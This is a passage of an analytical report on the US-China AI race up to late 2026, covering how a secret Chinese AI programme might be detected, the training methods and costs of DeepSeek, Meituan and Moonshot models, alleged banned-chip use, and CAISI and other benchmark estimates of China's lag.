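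Public evidence suggests that, up to December 2026, Chinese state policy was aimed much more at adopting AI and becoming self-reliant than at racing to AGI. The state could change course quickly, because it already funds the chipmakers, controls the banks and can order companies to share their data centres.

### How a secret programme would show

Public plans for AI adoption cannot rule out a secret programme, because a government hiding one would publish the same plans. Harithas suggests that China could conceal computing clusters in aluminium smelters or industrial parks near dams, and that America might learn of major advances one to two years late. A large smelter draws as much power as the largest AI sites, so electricity records might not reveal a hidden cluster.

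Cooling is harder to hide, because a smelter loses much of its heat through furnaces at several hundred degrees, while chips need rows of cooling towers or chillers. An analyst who found such equipment at a smelter would have good reason to suspect a data centre. A site that used cold river water could do without most of this equipment, and Epoch AI's method would then underestimate the site or miss it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group finds sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media as well as satellite images. The group's failure to find a secret site is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

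Chip supply limits how large a hidden cluster could be. By the end of 2026 China will have chips on its own territory equivalent to roughly three million H100s. The four Chinese sites in the table above hold about 300,000, a tenth of the total, so the estimates allow for a secret cluster of a few hundred thousand. One the size of Colossus 2 would take more than a third of the country's supply. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have noticeably fewer chips, and this would probably show in their accounts or in Huawei's deliveries.

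Researchers' movements would be another sign, because a serious programme would need many of the few hundred people who know how to train frontier models. If leading staff at several companies stopped publishing and left their jobs at about the same time, without starting new companies, commercial competition would not easily explain it.

The state might also requisition computing time on existing commercial clusters instead of building new ones. Satellite images would show no change. The signs would be companies turning customers away, delaying their own models or raising prices while their data centres ran at full power. A chip shortage can cause some of the same signs, so the most telling evidence would be a company that had plenty of chips but no new model to account for their use.

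## What Chinese developers report about training with fewer chips

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be "well ahead" of China in algorithms unless China stole their methods. Chinese developers have since published long technical reports on how they trained their models, often with the weights. The reports include dates, designs and computing budgets, so readers can test fairly directly whether Chinese researchers could find the important methods themselves.

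### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words). DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, weakened chips that Nvidia made for China.

The biggest saving in computation came from a design called a mixture of experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that processes every token. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses only the eight with the highest scores, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used per token.

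If the model keeps using the same experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts are used. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for idle ones.

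V3 also needs much less memory for the text it has already read. For every earlier token, a standard model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which let it relate that token to later ones. V3 shrinks the token's internal representation *h* to a short vector *c* and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

The model learns the three W matrices in training. V3 stores only *c* and a small vector for the token's position, a total of 576 numbers per layer. A standard design of the same size would store 32,768, or 57 times as many. Storing less mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

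DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in the eight-bit format FP8, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so a few unusually large numbers can ruin the precision of the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that a large value affects only its own block. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 results, so it moved the partial sums to more precise circuits at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in 16-bit training.

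Some of the engineering was a response to export controls. A mixture of experts sends data between chips constantly, and the H800's data links are slow. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote a schedule that let the chips send one batch of data while processing another.

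DeepSeek had already used its mixture of experts and its compressed memory in V2, released in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner wrote that China had produced none of the recent breakthroughs. Both techniques built on public Western research. For example, Google researchers had trained large mixtures of experts years earlier. But DeepSeek made its own improvements and published them.

### What the $5.6 million covers

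Researchers estimate the size of a training run with a simple rule. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when training works out how to correct it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. By the Epoch AI estimates that Aschenbrenner used, training GPT-4 took 2.4 to 12 times as much compute.

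V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen about sevenfold in that time. V3's saving is therefore roughly what his trend implies for a laboratory that keeps up with the field. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold to hundredfold American advantage, although Aschenbrenner expected a gap that large only "in a few years".

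DeepSeek priced the run by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported hours are believable. To finish the main stage of training in that time, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion useful operations a second, around 35% of its 16-bit maximum and 17% of its eight-bit maximum. Good engineers can reach that speed without hidden hardware.

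The price is much less than the cost of developing V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the price excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and assumes DeepSeek could rent chips by the hour. At the 2024 H100 price of $20,000 to $25,000, buying 2,048 chips would have cost $41 million to $51 million.

The experiments may have used more compute than the final run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. At a fifth, the whole V3 programme would have taken 14 million H800 hours, worth $28 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. The 2,048 chips could have done that much computing in about nine months. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia chips of the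 H100's generation. If he was right, V3's final run used about 4% of them.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which does the same. Both companies trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In his security chapter, Aschenbrenner had listed reinforcement learning among the breakthroughs that American laboratories needed to guard.

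*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in enough detail for others to try it. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from the base version of V3, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then compared the final answers with the known solution or, for coding problems, ran the code against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

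The training algorithm, called GRPO, scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions have to be difficult but not impossible. An older algorithm, PPO, requires training a second model of similar size to predict rewards, and GRPO does not.

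R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work without being shown how. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, the researchers therefore started with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and ordinary training on about 800,000 examples. Most of the 800,000 were reasoning problems that an earlier version of the model had solved.

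All this took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek reported for V3, the model R1 is built on. DeepSeek priced those hours at $294,000, which excludes both the training of V3 and the preliminary experiments it ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips.

### Independent discovery, public hints or copying

DeepSeek was working on reasoning before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Its researchers had published GRPO that February, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model by December, when the V3 report described using one from the R1 series to improve V3. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, published a similar method for its model Kimi k1.5 in the same week that R1 came out. It is more likely that any good team with a strong base model could have come up with the idea than that both companies stole the same secret.

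OpenAI also helped its competitors when it announced in September 2024 that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and was worth using chips on. R1-Zero's training took only about eight days on 512 H800s, so DeepSeek had time for many attempts in the four months before it released R1. Better security would not have prevented this, because OpenAI revealed the information itself when it launched o1. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in an interview quoted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* that even a closed OpenAI "cannot stop others from catching up".

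Copying probably contributed less to the reasoning method itself. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but they say they did not add such text deliberately. The data ended in July 2024, so it could not have included anything from o1-preview, which came out later, though text from older models may have made V3 a better starting point for R1. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so competitors had little of it to copy. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could still have improved R1's answers, but it would not have taught DeepSeek how to run the reinforcement learning.

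This account relies heavily on what DeepSeek says about its own work, and a stolen tip could have saved the company some time. But prior research and OpenAI's public announcement are enough to explain R1. Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be the next important step, but probably wrong that secrecy could keep it in America for long.

The episode still partly supports the idea of an American lead. OpenAI was first, and it may have had the method long before it released o1-preview. At the essay's growth rate of tenfold a year, a four-month lead amounts to about a factor of two in effective compute.

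### DeepSeek V4 and the question of its hardware

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. According to NVIDIA, the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion. Both need 73% less arithmetic than DeepSeek's V3.2 to produce a token, and 90% less memory for earlier text. Quartz (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained both versions on more than 32 trillion tokens. That implies training took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for V4-Pro, nearly three times as many as for V3, and at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash.

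Unlike the V3 report, DeepSeek's paper on V4 does not name the hardware it used for the main training stage, according to Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4*. News reports differ. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports more cautiously that Huawei claimed its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

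The cautious version is more credible. Huawei's statement covers only the smaller model, and "part of the training" could mean the reinforcement learning at the end, when the chips spend most of their time generating answers, which Ascends do relatively well. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascends, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Zero Future Tech infers from the state of Huawei's software that V4's main training stage almost certainly ran on Nvidia chips too.

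### Liang's leaked remarks and the banned chips

More information about DeepSeek's hardware came out in July 2026, when a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked. Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript was authentic, but its sources said DeepSeek had paused a new funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports about his comments, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that the transcript comes from a real meeting, even if some details are wrong.

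According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to the large internet companies. He said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He described DeepSeek's spending on Huawei mainly as support for a Chinese hardware industry. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, puts DeepSeek's total at 20,000 chips. Even if all of them were Nvidia Blackwells, they would equal about 50,000 H100s, less than 5% of Colossus 2's capacity.

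The 16,000 Ascends probably did little of V4's main training. At the speeds Cunningham assumes, they could have done the computation for V4-Pro's training in about two months. But Huawei was not due to ship the 950DT, the version with fast memory, until late 2026, months after the V4 preview. Cunningham's estimates suggest that the Ascends are being used to serve customers. They could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, and more with V4-Flash, while DeepSeek's paying customers need roughly 3 to 10 trillion.

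American officials have at least twice accused DeepSeek of using banned chips. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government got this information. Tom's Hardware also mentions several investigations into whether DeepSeek bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

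The officials published no evidence, so Liang's remark, if genuine, is the best public support for their claims. It suggests that DeepSeek can get banned chips, but doesn't show how many it has or what it trained on them. The size of the V4 run doesn't show whether DeepSeek used banned chips either, because at the speed it reported for V3, its 2,048 H800s could have done V4-Pro's main training in about five months.

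Liang also told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, according to a translation published by The Low Down. He attributed much of DeepSeek's lag to high-quality labelled data for post-training, which OpenAI and Anthropic had started collecting earlier, with more money and more chips. He said Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and he expected China to have largely solved the problem within a year.

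Liang attributes the American lead to an early start and expensive data rather than to secret algorithms. He was trying to reassure investors, who asked about training on Chinese chips more than anything else, so he had a reason to play down the chip shortage. But his view fits the record of R1, whose researchers first tested the method on a small model. He also thinks Chinese developers are better at saving compute because American companies have had less need to learn how.

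### LongCat 2.0 and training without Nvidia

The best evidence that Chinese-designed chips can train a large model comes from Meituan, a company known for food delivery. In June 2026 it announced LongCat 2.0 and said it had trained the model from scratch on over 35 trillion tokens, using more than 50,000 domestic chips (The Decoder, *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*). The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for an average token, so the training run took about 10²⁵ FLOPs. That is within the range of Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years earlier.

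Meituan did not name the chips but disclosed that they had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers from this that they were Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or something similar. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that other observers think they were 910Cs, partly because each of the two dies in a 910C has 64 gigabytes. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 "chips" could be 25,000 910Cs.

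In either case, the cluster may have relied more on foreign parts than Meituan's announcement implies, because many of these chips contain TSMC-made processors and foreign memory. LongCat 2.0 shows that Meituan could run a very large cluster of Chinese-designed chips, but not that Chinese factories could have supplied it on their own.

Meituan adapted the model to the weaknesses of these chips. It reduced how much earlier text the model processes at each step, and added a block of 135 billion parameters where the model can look up common word patterns instead of calculating them. It also grouped the machines into sets of up to 48 with fast connections, which it says made training about 30% faster.

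Cunningham finds the account technically plausible. He assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed while working, a rate Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and that failures and restarts took up a good part of the time. On those assumptions, the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. By his figures, each of DeepSeek's H800s did as much training work as about five of Meituan's chips.

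These are estimates because Meituan did not publish how long the run took, how fast the chips ran or how often they failed. Training LongCat 2.0 could have taken one month if it went smoothly or four if it was slow or interrupted, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone planning a run ten times as large.

Aschenbrenner argued that 7 nm chips were good enough to train powerful models if China used enough of them. LongCat 2.0 supports this claim. It also shows how quickly methods spread among Chinese companies. Only nine months earlier, Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) had described a much smaller mixture of experts, with 560 billion parameters. Companies that publish their methods and weights help each other catch up, so a newcomer such as Meituan can learn from DeepSeek without espionage.

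### Kimi K3 and the growth of Chinese training runs

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, is the largest of these models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025).

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train K3. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat 2.0, and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, although the simple formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. If Moonshot used no more text than for K2, the figure would be just under 10²⁵.

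| Model | Release | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Hardware for main training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | H800s |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | Over 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Unknown; Ascends did some of the training |
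| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | Over 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Unknown, probably Nvidia |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 48 billion | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Over 50,000 Chinese-designed chips |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Probably Nvidia |

If the estimate for K3 is right, the compute used in the largest of these runs grew almost sevenfold in 19 months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Aschenbrenner assumed that physical compute at the leading laboratories would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, which is almost the same rate. On that estimate, Chinese developers kept pace with his trend despite the chip controls. With the lower figure for K3, growth was only about twofold a year.

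In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with its own version, which needs less compute. Each part of such a layer keeps one matrix of fixed size, 128 numbers by 128, instead of storing an entry for every earlier token, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The other 24 layers use a version of DeepSeek's compressed memory. Moonshot used some of the compute it saved for reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks in 51 million small virtual machines.

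Moonshot says its new methods made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. That is a little below the roughly threefold yearly gain Aschenbrenner assumed for the whole field. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests Moonshot was improving its algorithms at close to that pace.

A shortage of compute still affected K3. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how developers of open models had quickly scaled up reinforcement learning and thinking time, while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot broke with that pattern, then had to stop accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough chips to serve them.

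Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory complete it in five days. He thinks a company developing such a model mostly on Chinese chips would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 chips would be large enough if Huawei delivers them.

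### Failed runs and research compute

According to their developers, V3, K2 and LongCat 2.0 all trained without a serious interruption. That may be true, but companies have little reason to publish failed runs. DeepSeek's reported trouble with Ascends in 2025, for example, became public through journalists. If Chinese companies abandoned several other large runs on domestic chips, LongCat 2.0 would be a lucky or expensive success, and training on Ascends would be less reliable than it appears.

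Published budgets also leave out most research. If the final run is a fifth of a programme's compute, developing K3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly what 10,000 H100s could do in a year at the speed DeepSeek reported for V3. China's stock at the end of 2026 equals about four million H100s, enough for dozens of unpublished programmes of that size, though most of the chips are used for other work and each company owns only part of the stock.

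American laboratories publish even less, so a paper can show that DeepSeek had a method by a certain date, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic lacked it. They may have used something like V3's techniques earlier, or have better ones that no Chinese developer has found. The Chinese reports are therefore much stronger evidence that China can produce important methods on its own than that it has caught up with American laboratories in algorithms.

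## Test results on how far Chinese models trail American ones

Technical reports can show that Chinese researchers have good methods, but comparing Chinese and American laboratories requires testing their finished models. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the best Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at only 3%, according to ifeng's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). Both figures can be right, because Chinese models are close to American ones on exam questions but much further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks.

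### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. It gives models sets of test tasks, called benchmarks, in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combines the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students:

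chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI fitted a formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Under the formula, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI scaled the scores so that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 13 times V4's, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

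To estimate the lag, CAISI plots the best American and Chinese models by release date, fits a line to each group and measures how many months separate the lines at the same score. It also looks for the American model closest in ability. For V4 that was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, a gap that matches the estimate from the first method.

A Chinese model usually scores between two American ones, so a direct comparison gives a range for how far it trails, based on when those two were released. Fitting a trend line to the scores gives a single number, but scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the number depends on the type of line, and that the line can hide a sudden change of pace. If a Chinese company made a real leap, a trend fitted to several years of models would show it late.

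### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI tested it in November 2025. CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and did not estimate how many months it trailed American models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 89.3% against 89.8% for GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics contests. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it solved 40%, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

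K2 Thinking also did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4 on both hacking benchmarks and on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Opus 4 was more than five months older, so K2 Thinking trailed by at least that long on this kind of work.

CAISI's results for V4 show the same split in more detail.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
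| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
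| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and by four on the other six. Against Opus 4.6, then about two months old, V4 is 16 points behind on the first three and slightly ahead on the rest.

DeepSeek's report on V4 includes none of those first three benchmarks. CAISI calculated that the tests DeepSeek did choose would put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of about two months. But DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 roughly three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

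In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

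The institutes also tested K3 on an attack against a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

The institutes did not convert these results into months. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of CFR interpreted them as a lag of about six months in hacking, and put China six to eight months behind overall. K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the difference in what attackers can use is probably smaller.

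### Smaller gaps on other measures

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index said the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported. The claim is based on scores from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2023 the best American model led by more than 300 points.

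Arena's points work much like CAISI's, so a lead of 39 means voters should prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. This small difference is good evidence that Chinese chatbots please their users, but a vote on a single answer can't show whether a model could complete a 20-hour task.

Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap between Chinese and American models using LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and short tasks. The gap was 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, a record low according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The analyst, Robert Lea, warned that such rankings change.

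Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This is a harder test than voting or short questions. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at four months. But Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

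Other estimates are longer. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) said that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may cause Chinese models to fall behind by up to nine months. That figure is the upper end of a forecast, so it carries less weight than the eight months CAISI measured.

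| Estimate | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | March | Votes on chatbot answers | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek | April | V4 and the frontier, by its own account | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May | V4 and American models in five areas | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June and October | LiveBench scores | 6%, then 3% |
| McGuire | July | Overall judgement | 6 to 8 months |
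| Mozilla | September | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Ahmed | November | Possible lag | Up to 9 months |

### How 3% can equal eight months

A percentage gap becomes a lag only when one knows how fast the leader's score is rising:

lag = gap in points ÷ points the leader gains each month

The LiveBench gap was 2.3 points, which would have put the Chinese model about five weeks behind if the best American score had been rising by two points a month, but nearly eight months behind if it had been rising by 0.3 points a month. Scores rise slowly when models already solve most of a test. GPT-5.5 got between 96% and 100% on CAISI's three mathematics contests, so even a far better model could hardly have scored higher.

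Percentages of an Arena score are also misleading, because only the differences between scores mean anything. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every model's score, its predictions about which model would win would stay the same, but the 39-point American lead would be about 9% instead of 2.7%.

LiveBench may also be a poor guide to performance on longer tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) tested how well different scores predict the length of task a model can complete. A combined score from many benchmarks explained 85% of the variation. LiveBench alone did worse than guessing the average for every model, and so did SWE-Bench Verified, on which V4 looks strong. Performance on long tasks matters most for Aschenbrenner's question of whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher.

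UK AISI reported in July that the gap varied with the type of hacking task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model four months older on short tasks and one seven months older on long simulated attacks.

### What unpublished tests add

Questions from public benchmarks often end up on web pages that developers later use for training, so a model may have seen the answers. Developers also tune their models for well-known tests because customers look at the scores. CAISI therefore uses held-out tests, whose questions are not public. It wrote PortBench and has not published the tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used are kept semi-private by a separate foundation, so only a few outside parties may have seen them.

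V4 probably scored lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified mainly because PortBench is harder, not because DeepSeek tuned the model for the public test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, and V4 fell from 74% to 44%. If tuning explained V4's drop, OpenAI's model must have been tuned about as much. PortBench probably also shows differences between strong and middling models that the public test misses. V4 trailed badly on CAISI's hacking benchmark too, which draws on challenges from a public platform.

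### Objections to CAISI's choices

CAISI's result depends heavily on how it weights the tests. Each of the five areas counts equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each in the V4 results. Those two benchmarks and PortBench, the three on which V4 did worst, therefore carry half the weight. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 20 percentage points with CAISI's weights, but would trail by 14 if all nine benchmarks counted equally. Weighting the areas equally is reasonable because it stops three similar mathematics contests from dominating, but nobody has shown that these five areas, weighted equally, are the right measure of progress towards AGI.

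Outsiders also can't check PortBench while its tasks are secret. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the hacking tasks. It ran every model with the same simple agent software and a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. This keeps the comparison even but may penalise a model that works better with other software or needs a higher limit. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

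The Commerce Department also has an interest in finding a long Chinese lag, because it runs the chip controls. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 properly. DeepSeek had at least as strong an interest in showing a short lag, and it picked its own tests.

The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more than statistical error does. V4's score has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points represent about two weeks of progress. Leaving out the three hardest benchmarks would cut V4's estimated lag from eight months to about two. CAISI's figure is still the best single estimate for work like AI research, because it includes the difficult tasks, but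 it is an average of areas where China has nearly caught up and areas where it is probably more than eight months behind.

### Models that stay inside American companies

CAISI compares publicly released models, which companies may have had for months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about half a year before releasing it. If an American laboratory holds its best model for three months and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a measured lag of eight months means an actual lag of eleven. CAISI's results for V4 also leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which UK AISI ranked alongside GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

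Chinese companies also have unreleased models. But those that release open weights compete for attention and have less reason to delay a release. DeepSeek, for example, published V4 as a preview.

This hidden part of the lead is especially important in Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects the intelligence explosion to begin inside a laboratory, with models that do AI research. A model can help its makers pull ahead for months before CAISI can test it. Laboratories increasingly use models for research. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1%, and AI agents do 5.7 working days of work each day for the average OpenAI researcher, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

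### What eight months are worth in computing power

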